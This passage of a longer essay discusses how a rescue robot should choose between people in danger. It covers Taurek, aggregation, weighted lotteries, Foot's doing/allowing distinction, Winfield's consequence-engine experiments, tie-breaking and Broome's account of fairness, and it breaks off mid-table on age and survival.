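Taurek makes an exception that matters for public robots. Suppose a volcano threatens many people at the north end of an island and a few at the south end, and the coastguard has one ship. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to sail north, because the islanders share the ship and could all have agreed beforehand to use it for the larger group. If nobody knows where they will be when the volcano erupts, that policy gives everybody the best chance of rescue. With five people at one end and one at the other, someone equally likely to be any of the six has an 83% chance of rescue under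 the policy and a 50% chance if the captain flips a coin.

A rescue robot owned by a city is much more like the coastguard's ship than like David's drug, so even someone who agrees with Taurek could program it to save the larger group.

The agreement breaks down if people know in advance which group they will be in. A family that lives alone at the south end would pay for a ship that always goes north first. Taurek thinks such people could fairly demand an equal share of the benefit, perhaps through a coin toss, or else a lower price. Parfit objects that this reasoning would also support a coin toss between five lives and David's umbrella, since David would be paying for a service that never protects it. He thinks the five should pay David's share instead. That would remove the unfair charge, but the ship would still go north first in an eruption.

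### The second person in the larger group

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have tried to show, without adding people's claims together, that a rescuer must save the larger group. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, illustrates their argument. If only Alan and Bob need a drug and the rescuer can save only one of them, the rescuer may choose either. Suppose Christine needs it too, and the rescuer can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. If the rescuer may still choose either side, Christine's presence seems to have changed nothing, although her life matters as much as theirs. Kamm and Scanlon conclude that Alan's claim balances Bob's and that Christine's breaks the tie in favour of saving her and Bob.

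Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference under the permissive rule, because the rescuer may now save her and must do so if he saves Bob. Suppose a fourth person, Diane, joins Bob and Christine. Under the rule "save the many", the rescuer already had to go to them, so the only difference Diane makes is that he must now save her too. If that is enough of a difference for Diane, it should be enough for Christine. Insisting that Christine's presence must also determine where the rescuer goes assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

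Otsuka (2000) objects in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* that the argument still combines claims. Alan's claim ties with each of Bob's and Christine's separately, and he loses only when the rescuer weighs their claims together against his.

One reply, in Kamm's (2005) *Aggregation and two moral methods*, examines what a comparison between individuals involves. On her account of balancing, the rescuer sets Alan against Bob, which leaves nobody to set against Christine. This avoids adding up a total, but Christine's claim is still decisive only because Bob's has already balanced Alan's.

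The philosopher Iwao Hirose compares outcomes instead of claims. It is equally good if only Alan lives or if only Bob lives. It is better if Bob and Christine both live than if only Bob does, because Christine gains and nobody loses. So it must also be better if Bob and Christine live than if only Alan does. Critics object that the rescuer cannot save Bob alone, but this objection seems weak, since people can compare two outcomes by way of a third that nobody can bring about. Taurek can give a better answer by denying that Alan's survival and Bob's are *equally* good and saying only that neither is better. In that case, the survival of both Bob and Christine need not be better than Alan's, even though it is better than Bob's alone.

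A case of Kamm's suggests that some extra benefits should not break a tie. A rescuer can save one person, or save another and also cure a third person's sore throat. *How to Count Sore Throats*, by Bourguignon and Mossé, defends the judgement that the rescuer should still toss a coin. If the sore throat decided the matter, one person would lose a fair 50% chance of living, which no number of sore throats can outweigh. Christine has far more at stake than a sore throat. But compared with a coin toss, saving the larger group raises her chance of living from 50% to 100% and lowers Alan's from 50% to zero. Her gain equals his loss, so the tie remains unless Bob's gain also counts. The most straightforward defence of saving Bob and Christine is therefore to accept that their claims can be added together.

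### When comparing people one at a time goes in circles

In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka gives another reason to accept adding. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. For three of them, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. The fourth person regains one arm with the first pill, the other arm with the second and one leg with the third.

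| Plan | People in the group of three who regain both arms | Limbs the fourth person regains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose the doctor doesn't add up claims and always prefers to prevent the greater loss to an individual. She prefers plan 1 to plan 2, because the one pill they assign differently would restore two limbs to someone in the group but only one to the fourth person. For the same reason, she prefers plan 2 to plan 3 and plan 3 to plan 4. But when she compares plan 4 with plan 1, the fourth person stands to gain three limbs and each of the others only two, so she prefers plan 4 and therefore ranks every plan below some other plan.

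A program that followed her rule could switch between plans forever, or choose one just because of the order in which it compared them. If it added up the restored limbs, it would get totals of 6, 5, 4 and 3, and choose plan 1.

The problem affects anyone who combines the two parts of the doctor's rule. Taurek can avoid it because he denies that a rescuer must prevent the greater of two losses, but then he has to allow the rescuer to save one person's arm instead of another person's life.

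### Weighted lotteries

Someone who thinks numbers matter may still object that David never gets a chance. A weighted lottery gives him one. The rescuer draws one of the six names at random and saves that person, along with everybody who can be saved at the same time. This gives the five a 5/6 chance of being saved and David a 1/6 chance. Jens Timmermann and Ben Saunders have defended weighted lotteries in rescue cases. Reich, in *On Giving a Chance to Minorities*, defends one for a choice between one stranger and five, with self-driving cars in mind.

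The expected number of survivors is 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 1, or about 4.33. The last column gives the survival chance for someone equally likely to be any of the six.

| Method | David's chance | Chance of each of the five | Expected survivors | Chance before knowing one's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4.33 | 0.72 |

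The obvious objection is that a rescuer who uses the lottery knowingly risks more deaths. Each lottery carries a one-in-six chance that four more people will die than necessary. Over 300 such emergencies, that comes to about 200 additional deaths.

A defender of the lottery can reply that this loss has a limit. With *n* people against one, the lottery saves on average (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) fewer people than always choosing the larger group, which is less than one life however large the group. A fair coin saves on average (*n* − 1)/2 fewer. With fifty against one, the average loss is 0.96 of a life for the lottery and 24.5 lives for the coin. So someone who finds Taurek's coin absurd for large groups need not find the lottery absurd. The limit applies to each emergency, though, and a city's robots may face many, so the losses could add up.

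Scanlon objects that forgoing a lottery is not unfair to David. In a passage Doggett quotes, Scanlon says the rescuer has already taken the importance of saving David fully into account and has no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". Parfit admits that giving people equal chances has some value, but thinks the larger number of lives outweighs it. He adds that David is unlucky to be alone, and that a random draw only transfers bad luck to other people.

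A supporter of the lottery can answer that full consideration is worth little to David if he is certain to die. This explains why he would want a chance, but to give him one, each of the five must give up a one-in-six chance of living. The lottery therefore makes sense only if giving everyone some chance is valuable in itself, and worth two-thirds of a life here.

### Many small harms against one death

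If claims add up without limit, enough headaches can outweigh a life. The consequence engine that let one person fall to prevent three low-speed collisions had a similar problem. Limited aggregation is meant to avoid this by adding up some claims and ignoring others. Voorhoeve bases his principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, on the common judgements that a rescuer should save many people from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death, and that no number of very minor harms can outweigh a death.

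In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar explains the test Voorhoeve uses to decide which claims are relevant. A person's claim to avoid a smaller harm is irrelevant if she would have a duty to accept that harm to save the person with more at stake. For example, she would have to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so headaches do not count against a death, but she would not have to give up her legs, so the loss of legs does count. The rescuer discards the irrelevant claims, adds up the rest on each side and saves the side with the larger total.

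Suppose a death scores 100, a lost leg 40 and a headache 0.1. The rescuer should save three people from losing a leg each rather than save one life, because the three legs score 120 in total. Ten thousand headaches would score 1,000, but headaches are irrelevant to a death, so the rescuer should save the life rather than prevent them. Under the relevance test, people may disagree about which harms are relevant because they have different views about how much a person must sacrifice for a stranger.

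One difficulty for limited aggregation is that the importance of a claim depends on what it competes with. Joe Horton argued in 2018 that this creates a "fatal dilemma". Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes the dilemma this way. Some versions of limited aggregation let a losing group overtake a winning one even when the winning group has gained more and stronger claims, while others let two losing groups beat two winning groups once the rescuer combines them.

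An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a lost finger scores 5 and is relevant to a lost leg, but not to paralysis or death. The robot can save five people's legs, for a total of 200, or fifty people's fingers, for a total of 250. It chooses the fingers. Now add to the leg group one person who will otherwise be paralysed, with a score of 90, and add to the finger group two people who will otherwise die, with a total score of 200. The fingers no longer count, because they are now weighed against paralysis. The leg group scores 290 and the finger group only 200, so the robot lets the two people die. It would have saved them if the choice had been only between them and the person facing paralysis.

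Hart argues that the supposed dilemma is not a real one and does not defeat limited aggregation. A defender of limited aggregation can say that the reversal has a good explanation, because people who would only lose a finger should stand aside once somebody else may be paralysed. That explains why the fingers stop counting, but it is less convincing to the two people who die because the other group happens to include five people whose legs are in danger.

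Risk creates another problem for views on which no number of migraines can outweigh a death. Suppose a robot can either prevent a migraine that one person would certainly get or protect somebody else from a one-in-a-million chance of death. It seems reasonable to prevent the migraine, since people accept small risks of death for much less, such as driving to the shop for popcorn and chocolate (Lazar's example). But if a robot makes this choice a million times, on average one person dies so that a million people can avoid migraines. On these views, that looks like the wrong result. Horton (2020) uses risk and repeated decisions to argue against such views in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*.

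Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises without risk. Wu attributes it to certain principles about how choices over time should fit together, and rejects those principles. This reply may help a person who meets one case at a time, but it helps a robot's designer less, because a single decision about the program settles all million cases at once.

### B against D and E

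At the flooded underpass, the robot goes to D and E if it adds up their gains of 0.3 each, and to B, whose gain is 0.5, if it compares people one at a time. Unlike in the drug case, each person in the larger group has less to gain than B. Kamm and Scanlon's argument therefore does not support saving D and E, because B's claim and D's are not tied and so E's claim cannot break a tie.

Limited aggregation also sends the robot to D and E. Nobody would have a duty to give up a 30% chance of living to give a stranger a 50% chance, so D's and E's claims are relevant and the robot adds them together. But suppose thirty people were trapped together instead, each of whom would gain only a 2% chance of living, for the same total gain of 0.6. If each of them has a duty to give up that 2% chance to give B a 50% chance, their claims are irrelevant and the robot goes to B. Over a thousand such floods,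 about a hundred more people would die than if the robot had gone to the thirty each time. Each of those deaths is as serious as B's would be, so it is hard to defend ignoring the thirty claims as if only headaches were at stake.

Anyone who wants to give B, D and E equal chances must decide whether to equalize their chances of a rescue attempt or their chances of survival. If the robot flips a fair coin, B's overall chance of survival is 65% and D's and E's are 55% each, because an attempt helps B more. To equalize their chances of survival, the robot would have to go to B with probability 3/8, which gives each of them a 58.75% chance.

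A weighted lottery that draws one of the three names sends the robot to B a third of the time. Each of those trips saves 0.1 fewer people on average, so the lottery leads to only about one additional death every thirty floods. Giving everyone a fair chance loses the fewest lives when the groups' total gains are close, which is also when it is hardest to tell which total is larger. If each of the six probabilities had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a robot that chose the group with the larger estimated total gain would wrongly go to B about 34% of the time.

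### Injuring one person to save others

So far, the robot has only had to decide whom to help. Harm minimisation, the rule of choosing the action with the smallest expected total harm, would also let it injure somebody to help others. Most people who would give the drug to the five would not let a surgeon kill a healthy person and use his organs to save five patients. Kamm (2024) explains in *Who Turned the Trolley?* that philosophers use this transplant case against the view that it is always right to ensure that the greater number survive.

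Foot's explanation is that people have a stricter duty to avoid injuring others than to help them. The doctor with the scarce drug chooses between helping one patient and helping five, so the doctor can decide by how many would be helped. The surgeon would injure one person to help five. Foot also imagines the driver of a runaway tram who can steer towards five workers or one. He will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. A robot whose brakes have failed would be in the same position.

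Saving the larger group can be wrong even if the injury it causes is unintended. In another of Foot's cases, a hospital could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release deadly fumes into the room of a patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect of no use to anyone, but Foot still thinks making the gas would be wrong.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made the tram case harder by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he injures nobody, yet many people think he may send the tram towards the one worker. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot answers that the bystander is diverting a fatal sequence of events already under way rather than starting a new one. She likewise thinks people may divert a flood towards an area where fewer will drown, but may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more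 people than the flood.

She also describes two rescues similar to what a robot might face. In both, a team in a jeep is hurrying to save five people from the tide. In the first, the team hears of someone in danger elsewhere and has to leave him to die. In the second, a man is trapped on the narrow road and is safe unless someone drives over him. If the team keeps going, one person dies and five live in both cases, but Foot thinks the team may continue only in the first.

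Suppose that only D and E are in the water at the underpass and a man is stuck on the only ramp. If the robot drives past him, it has a 40% chance of killing him. Under harm minimisation, the robot should drive down the ramp, because the expected number of lives saved (0.6) is greater than the expected number lost (0.4). Under Foot's reasoning, it should stop, although D and E will then probably die.

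Knocking somebody aside is sometimes acceptable. The robot that blocked a woman's path to a hole risked hurting her, but for her own benefit. Pushing a bystander may also be acceptable if it saves lives and the bystander gets only a bruise. Foot does not claim that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, and she leaves open what to do when a great many lives are at stake.

A designer could apply Foot's distinction before counting anyone. The program would first discard any action that would make the robot seriously injure someone otherwise safe, and then choose the rescue with the greatest gain. A consequence engine that records only who ends up hurt cannot do this, because it gives the same score to a man the robot runs over and a man the robot fails to reach. The engine would also have to record whether the robot caused the harm. The designer would still need a threshold for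 acceptable risk, since a heavy machine forbidden to create any risk for bystanders could never move through a crowd.

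## Breaking ties and keeping to a decision

Even with a rule for whose gain counts and whom it may put at risk, a robot can find two people with equal claims. It must then pick one and stay with that choice long enough to complete the rescue. In the best-known experiment on this problem, the robot often failed because it did not stay with its choice.

### The robot that kept changing direction

Winfield and colleagues used three e-puck robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 m. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. One robot, the rescuer, ran the consequence engine and received each robot's position from a tracking system. The other two stood in for humans. They started facing the hole, at equal distances from it, and could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole. To save one of them, the rescuer had to drive into its path and make it swerve away.

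With only one stand-in to rescue, the robot succeeded every time. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, explains that the team added a second because they felt a paper needed more than "we built it and it works just fine". They left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should write it and because they wanted to test the robot on a balanced dilemma.

| Stand-ins saved | Number of runs |
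|---|---|
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

Over the 33 runs, the rescuer saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins, so each had on average a one-in-three chance. Winfield says that there was clearly time to save one even in the 14 runs in which the rescuer saved neither. A robot that tossed a coin at the start and stuck to the result would therefore have given each stand-in at least an even chance. With so few runs, the true rate of saving neither could plausibly be from about 27% to 59%, but even 27% is poor for a robot that never failed when it had only one person to save.

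The videos showed that the rescuer failed because it would set off towards one stand-in, detect almost immediately that the other was in danger too, and turn towards that one instead. In one failed run, it detected both dangers 5.7 seconds after the start, was still undecided at 7.6 seconds and had missed its chance to save either by 10.5 seconds. It then turned round and carried on to its own goal.

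The consequence engine started afresh every half-second and kept no record of which stand-in the robot had been heading for. This helped when one person was in danger, because each new simulation corrected the errors of the last as the robot got closer. But when two people were in danger, nothing in the program favoured finishing a rescue the robot had already begun.

Hesitation does less harm when there is time to spare. In the three runs where the rescuer saved both stand-ins, it happened to deal with one quickly enough to reach the other. *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) also shows a clip from a later experiment, coded by Dieter Vanderelst, in which an "indecisive robot" saves both, though one clip doesn't give a success rate.

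### What a change of direction costs

Suppose a man and a woman are each six seconds away from a robot, in opposite directions, and each has eight seconds left. The robot can save either of them with two seconds to spare, but not both, because crossing from one to the other takes 12 seconds.

If the robot drives towards the man for 1.5 seconds and then turns back, it needs another 1.5 seconds to return to its starting point and six more to reach the woman. It arrives after nine seconds, one second too late. Each second of driving the wrong way delays its arrival by two seconds, so the robot can change its target only within the first second. A robot that reversed at every half-second update would be back where it started after three seconds, with five seconds left, too few to reach anyone.

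Standing still for a second delays the rescue by one second, while driving the wrong way for a second delays it by two. The robot could therefore spend two seconds measuring before it moved and still save either person, but it could spend only one second driving towards a guess that it might reverse. Without a sharp deadline, waiting no longer has an advantage. If the first guess is right half the time, driving for a second while deciding causes no delay in half the cases and a two-second delay in the other half. The average delay is one second, the same as if the robot had waited.

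### Committing to a target

The simplest remedy is to make the robot keep its target:

1. If the robot has no target, it chooses one by its priority rule and breaks any tie.
2. At each later update it keeps that target, even if somebody else now scores higher.
3. It drops the target only if the person is safe, has died or is out of reach, and then returns to step 1.

One of Asimov's fixes for the First Law works the same way. A reader pointed this out in a comment on Winfield's post, quoting the novel *The Robots of Dawn*.

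*PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar commitment into a simulated team of search-and-rescue robots. A central program assigns tasks by auction. When the team finds a new victim, the program holds another auction, but robots already on a rescue don't take part. A robot can still give up on someone it is guiding to an exit if it has waited too long for the person to catch up or has made no progress. The program then returns that rescue to the waiting list. Lesser problems, such as a blocked path during exploration, lead to new assignments only after several have accumulated, so a single minor problem doesn't redirect the whole team.

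Commitment goes wrong when the robot learns something important on the way. Suppose that half a second after it sets off towards the man, its microphone picks up voices revealing that two children are trapped with the woman. It could turn back, reach all three after seven seconds and save them. A committed robot would carry on to the man and let the three die. Step 3 doesn't help, because the man is still alive and within reach.

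### Switching only for a large enough advantage

A more flexible robot switches only if the other person's advantage exceeds a margin that covers the time lost. Suppose there is no sharp deadline and each second of delay lowers a person's chance of survival by five percentage points. After driving towards the man for 1.5 seconds, the robot could reach him 6 seconds after the start, or turn back and reach the woman after 9. The three extra seconds would lower her chance by 15 points. The robot should therefore turn back only if her benefit from an equally prompt rescue would exceed his by more than 15 points. After half a second, the extra delay would be only one second and the margin five points. The margin widens as the robot gets closer to the man, so a discovery that justifies turning back early on may not justify it later.

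A program that recalculates both rescue gains from the robot's current position already accounts for this delay. It still needs a margin for measurement error, because the two gains are nearly equal just after the robot sets off, and a small error can reverse their order. Vanderelst and Winfield used a fixed margin of 0.2 for this purpose.

Such a margin has to be wider for repeated comparisons than for a single one. Suppose two people would gain equally, each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of five points, and the robot compares them every half-second for six seconds. With a margin of 14 points, one comparison triggers a needless switch only about 2% of the time, but over 12 comparisons the chance of at least one is about 25%. (This ignores the robot's growing advantage with the person it is approaching.) A margin of 21 points reduces that chance to under 2%,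 but the robot then ignores real advantages of up to 20 points. Averaging several readings is better if the robot can take them quickly, since the average of four independent readings has half the error of one.

The program should also check that the robot can still reach the new target in time. With the eight-second deadlines, the robot should not turn back after the first second, however large the advantage, because everyone on the other side would be dead by the time it arrived.

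There may be a moral reason for a wider margin than the arithmetic requires. A man who sees a robot coming may stop trying to reach the bank and wait for it. If the robot then turns away, he is worse off than if it had never set out, and turning away is closer to harming him than to failing to help him. How much this should count depends on what he gave up, which the robot may not be able to measure.

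### What counts as a tie

Two claims can be tied in at least three ways, and a program should not treat them all alike.

In an *exact tie*, the program calculates the same score for both people. Exact ties are rare with measured probabilities but common with coarse scores and thresholds. For example, two people heading for the hole in the Winfield experiment would both score 10. Even a slight improvement on one side breaks an exact tie.

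In a *measurement tie*, the scores differ by less than the robot can reliably detect. Suppose two people's true rescue gains are 0.50 and 0.48, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The higher estimate will belong to the person with more to gain about 56% of the time, so following it would save only about one more life in 900 such choices than tossing a coin would. The designer can therefore treat these two people as tied. If another reading takes little time, the robot should take it before breaking the tie.

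A third sort of tie persists even when one side clearly offers more. In Kamm's sore throat case, a rescuer can save only one of two strangers, and saving one of them would also cure a sore throat. If the rescuer should still toss a coin, the strangers' claims are not exactly equal, because the extra benefit would break an exact tie. Better sensors would not help, because nothing about the case is uncertain.

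A program that adds up every benefit will never detect this sort of tie, because the sore throat always makes one total larger, so the designer has to specify which benefits may decide between two lives. The consequence engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* chooses among equally ethical actions by taking the one that brings the robot closest to its own goal. But if a stranger's sore throat should not determine who lives, a shorter drive for the robot can hardly be an acceptable reason.

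### When ties do not carry over

Treating two people as tied whenever their gains differ by no more than 0.05 causes the same problem as the 5 cm tolerance for distances. If Rosa would gain 0.50 from a rescue, Sam 0.47 and Tara 0.44, then Rosa ties with Sam and Sam ties with Tara, but Rosa's gain exceeds Tara's by 0.06, so those two do not tie. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce analysed such orderings in 1956 and called them semiorders. His example was a row of cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the one before, so that people can tell the first cup from the last even though they cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups.

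This can cause errors in a program that goes through a list, compares each person with the best so far and breaks ties as it meets them. Suppose it breaks ties by distance, with Tara nearest to the robot and Rosa furthest away.

| Order of the list | First comparison | Second comparison | Robot goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, Sam, Tara | Tie, and Sam is nearer | Tie, and Tara is nearer | Tara |
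| Tara, Sam, Rosa | Tie, and Tara is nearer | Rosa beats Tara | Rosa |
| Rosa, Tara, Sam | Rosa beats Tara | Tie, and Sam is nearer | Sam |

The same three people in the same places produce three different rescues, and in the first the robot goes to someone with clearly less to gain than Rosa. The program can avoid this by postponing the tie-break:

1. It finds the largest gain.
2. It keeps everyone whose gain is within 0.05 of the largest.
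3. It breaks the tie among those who remain.

Rosa and Sam remain, whatever the order of the list. Tara is excluded because she would clearly gain less than Rosa, while Sam might gain as much as Rosa. Tara might object that the robot cannot distinguish her from Sam, who still has a chance. The reason for excluding her is less comforting to somebody at 0.449 than to somebody at 0.2, but any cut-off excludes a person who only just missed it. The program should still keep Tara in its records, because if Rosa climbs out unaided, Sam has the largest gain and Tara is tied with him.

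### Nearest or first noticed

A robot should include travel time and later rescues when it calculates what each choice would achieve. Being close to the robot often improves a person's prospects, and going to the nearest person first can also help somebody else. Suppose a man is two seconds away from the robot and a woman is four seconds away in the opposite direction, and both have eight seconds left. If the robot goes to him first, it reaches him after two seconds and her after eight, just in time. If it starts with her, it reaches him after ten, too late. If the options still tie after the robot has taken all this into account, choosing the nearest person does nothing more for anybody's survival.

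Distance can decide whom a robot rescues first even when one victim is in more danger. Dimša and colleagues designed an auction that scores each possible rescue by multiplying a fixed reward by the robot's suitability for rescue work, then subtracting the distance to the victim and a penalty for targets near other robots' exploration. If one robot is free and two victims are waiting, it will normally go to the nearer one, because the score doesn't include how much danger each victim is in.

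The *first noticed* rule is fast, and it fits well with commitment, since the robot can set off at once and ignore anyone with an equal claim whom it notices later. Something like this rule decided many of the runs in Bristol. But whom a robot notices first depends on which way its camera faces, how well lit a person is and whether she can shout, so an unconscious woman under debris will tend to come last.

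Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that when a "natural" lottery may be biased, that can be a reason to set up an artificial one instead. He started from a public outcry over the use of lotteries to allocate school places in Brighton and Hove, but his argument suits robots well, because a programmer can test a random number generator for bias much more easily than the accidents that determine who catches a robot's attention. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, contrasts random procedures with contests of skill as ways to resolve ties. A robot that goes to whoever signals first is running such a contest, which badly injured people will usually lose.

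### A default that always favours the same person

*First in the list* is the easiest tie-breaker to program and test because the robot does the same thing every time, but this consistency is also its drawback. Other defaults can have the same effect even if nobody has written down an order of people, as happened in a simulation in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt the hole experiment on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could not tell that a human was in danger until that human had moved at least once. Until then, it headed for its own goal. It could not reach the goal in a single move, so it always moved first to the same far corner, which was the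 safe square closest to the goal.

That corner determined whom the robot could save. Whenever both humans moved towards the hole together, it lay between the robot and human 2, so the robot could not reach her without falling in. A probabilistic model checker showed that human 1 never fell into the hole and that human 2 fell in with probability 0.71875 (23/32).

The program did not rank human 1 above human 2. The difference came from a route the robot chose before anyone was visibly in danger, a choice that looked like navigation with no ethical significance. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among the safe squares equally far from the hole. If that swapped the two humans' positions half the time, each would fall with a probability of about 0.36, so the same number of people would fall on average, but the two would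 share the risk equally.

The figure matters little outside the simulation, where the robot could cross the whole grid in one step. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield say that their probabilities are very different from those of the physical experiment. The pattern is more worrying, because an ordinary safety check would not have revealed it. The proof that the robot saved either human whenever it had a safe path still held, because there was no safe path for human 2.

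A designer can look for such defaults by running every test again with the two people swapped. If they have equal claims, swapping them should also swap their chances of rescue. If the person in one position keeps being chosen, some part of the program is breaking ties, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Why a lottery might be fair

A coin toss gives two tied people equal chances, but harm minimisation gives no reason to toss one. If going to the man and going to the woman each lead to one expected death, so does choosing between them at random. The economist Peter Diamond used this point in 1967 against John Harsanyi's utilitarian theory, since many people feel that the random choice is fair and therefore better. In *Selecting people randomly*, Broome (1984) likewise argues that a utilitarian approach cannot adequately explain when fairness requires a random choice.

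John Broome gave his own explanation in the essay "Fairness" (1990), which Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, reconstructs. Broome uses "claim" in a narrower sense than usual, for a reason to give someone a good that is a duty owed to that person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fairness requires a rescuer to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, and so to treat equal claims equally.
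2. If two people have equal claims and only one can be saved, the only perfectly equal outcome is to save neither.
3. That would waste a life. Claims also call for satisfaction, and this and the benefit of a rescue can outweigh the unfairness of saving only one.
4. A lottery still ends unequally, but it treats the two equally in one respect, because each has the same chance.
5. A lottery is therefore less fair than saving nobody, but fairer than simply picking one of them.

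Broome calls what a lottery gives each person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction".

The second step implies that if the stand-ins in Bristol had been people with equal claims, the 14 runs in which both fell into the hole would have been perfectly fair, and the 16 in which the robot saved one would not. Broome can accept this because he does not think fairness is all that matters, and he would not recommend the robot that dithered. In his 2010 paper, Saunders objects to making fairness purely relative and denying that it requires anyone's claim to be satisfied. The objection has some force here, since it would be odd to say that a robot treated two drowning people fairly by ignoring them both.

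Peter Stone and Tim Henning reject the idea that a chance can substitute for the good itself. The person who loses the toss drowns just as surely as if there had been no toss, so it is hard to see how her claim has been even partly satisfied. Piller replies that this misreads Broome. He takes Broome to mean that the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of *fairness*, not the loser's claim, and that the argument works whether or not a chance has any value of its own. This answers the objection, but Broome still needs to explain why equal chances are the kind of equality that matters, which Piller mostly takes as given. A rule that always saves the person whose name comes first in the alphabet also treats everyone equally in one respect, since it applies the same test to all.

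Another objection concerns unequal claims. Broome thinks that weaker claims deserve some satisfaction too, so he proposes lotteries weighted by the strength of each claim. Brad Hooker imagines that one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery might give the second person one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. Hooker sees no unfairness in simply giving it to the person who would otherwise die.

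Piller answers that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery when claims are very unequal, because the risk of a grossly unfair outcome is worse than the unfairness of ignoring the weaker claim. When claims are nearly equal, the theory fits common judgement better than Hooker's view does. Broome starts from two equally needy people, for whom a 50% chance each is fair. He argues that if one of them were very slightly less needy, it would be implausible to call giving that person no chance fair. That is also a good reason not to let a difference of 0.02 in estimated rescue gain settle who lives.

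James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that Broome's theory requires someone to quantify the strengths of claims, and Sharadin argues that their objection does not undermine Broome's account of fairness. Whoever is right, the difficulty is smallest for ties, because a robot that treats two people as tied can give each a half chance of rescue without calculating how strong their claims are.

Broome's view on saving larger groups also limits lotteries to close cases. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that the rescuer should save the five because the greater good overrides fairness. When the choice is between two people who would gain equally, neither rescue does more good, so fairness still supports tossing a coin.

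A designer who rejects Broome's theory still has a reason to use a lottery. In an exact tie, a lottery does not reduce the expected number of lives saved, and it prevents the program from repeatedly failing the same kind of person, as a fixed order or a biased sensor would. This argument is closer to Saunders's and does not assume that a lost coin toss is worth anything to the person who drowns.

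### Drawing once

A lottery works only if the robot commits to the result. Suppose the robot with six seconds to travel and eight seconds available tossed a new fair coin at every half-second update to choose its direction. It would reach a person only if, within 16 steps, it took 12 more steps toward that person than toward the other. It would save somebody about once in 200 emergencies.

The program should draw lots once, record the result and keep to it until the rescue ends or new information justifies a switch. Investigators can then use the record to check whether the draw was random and whether the robot followed it.

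If a third person with an equal claim appears soon after the draw, the robot can turn towards her with probability 1/3 and otherwise keep its target. All three then have an equal chance of rescue, because each of the first two had a 1/2 chance of being chosen and a 2/3 chance of remaining the target if chosen, which multiply to 1/3. A new draw among all three would give the same chances, but the robot would change direction with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. Either method works only while the robot can still reach the newcomer in time. After that, giving her an equal chance could send the robot away from someone it could have saved.

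## Which personal characteristics may count

Two people in danger usually differ in ways that a lottery ignores. One may be 20 and the other 80, or one may have caused the accident that endangered them both. A rescuer who chooses between them based on such a difference needs a reason why it should matter, and a robot also needs a way to detect it.

Doctors have argued for decades about which personal characteristics should count, because there are often too few organs, vaccines and ventilators for everyone who needs them. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sort the proposals into eight principles, each of which uses different information about a patient.

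| Principle | What it takes into account | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Nothing | Include |
| First come, first served | When the patient arrived | Exclude |
| Sickest first | Prospects without treatment | Exclude |
| Youngest first | Age | Include |
| Save the most lives | Whether treatment would save the patient | Include |
| Prognosis | Years of life gained | Include |
| Instrumental value | What the patient can do for others | Include in some public health emergencies |
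| Reciprocity | What the patient has done for others | Only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses |

They exclude principles that let irrelevant facts decide. For example, first come, first served favours rich and well-connected people, who hear about a treatment sooner and travel faster. They reject sickest first because, in a lasting shortage, a patient who is less ill today may be just as ill next month, when organs will still be scarce. Kerstein and Bognar (2010), in *Complete Lives in the Balance*, reply that this shows only that other things matter too, not that present need is irrelevant. The argument is also weaker at the flooded underpass, where the danger will be over within minutes.

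Persad and colleagues combine five of the principles (youngest first, prognosis, save the most lives, lottery and, in emergencies, instrumental value) into the "complete lives system". It gives the best chances to people aged roughly 15 to 40.

### Predicting survival and ranking lives

Some facts matter because they help predict whether a rescue will work, such as the body temperature of someone in cold water. Others matter only if one person's life is worth more than another's or one person has a stronger claim to help. Age can matter for either reason. An 80-year-old may be less likely to survive hypothermia, but someone could also rank her claim lower because they think she has already had her share of life.

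A designer can move from predicting survival to ranking people just by changing how far ahead the program looks. In an invented case, a robot can pull only one of two people from a river, and whoever it leaves will drown. The table gives each person's chance of being alive at a later date if rescued.

| Person | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 80 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
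| Man aged 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

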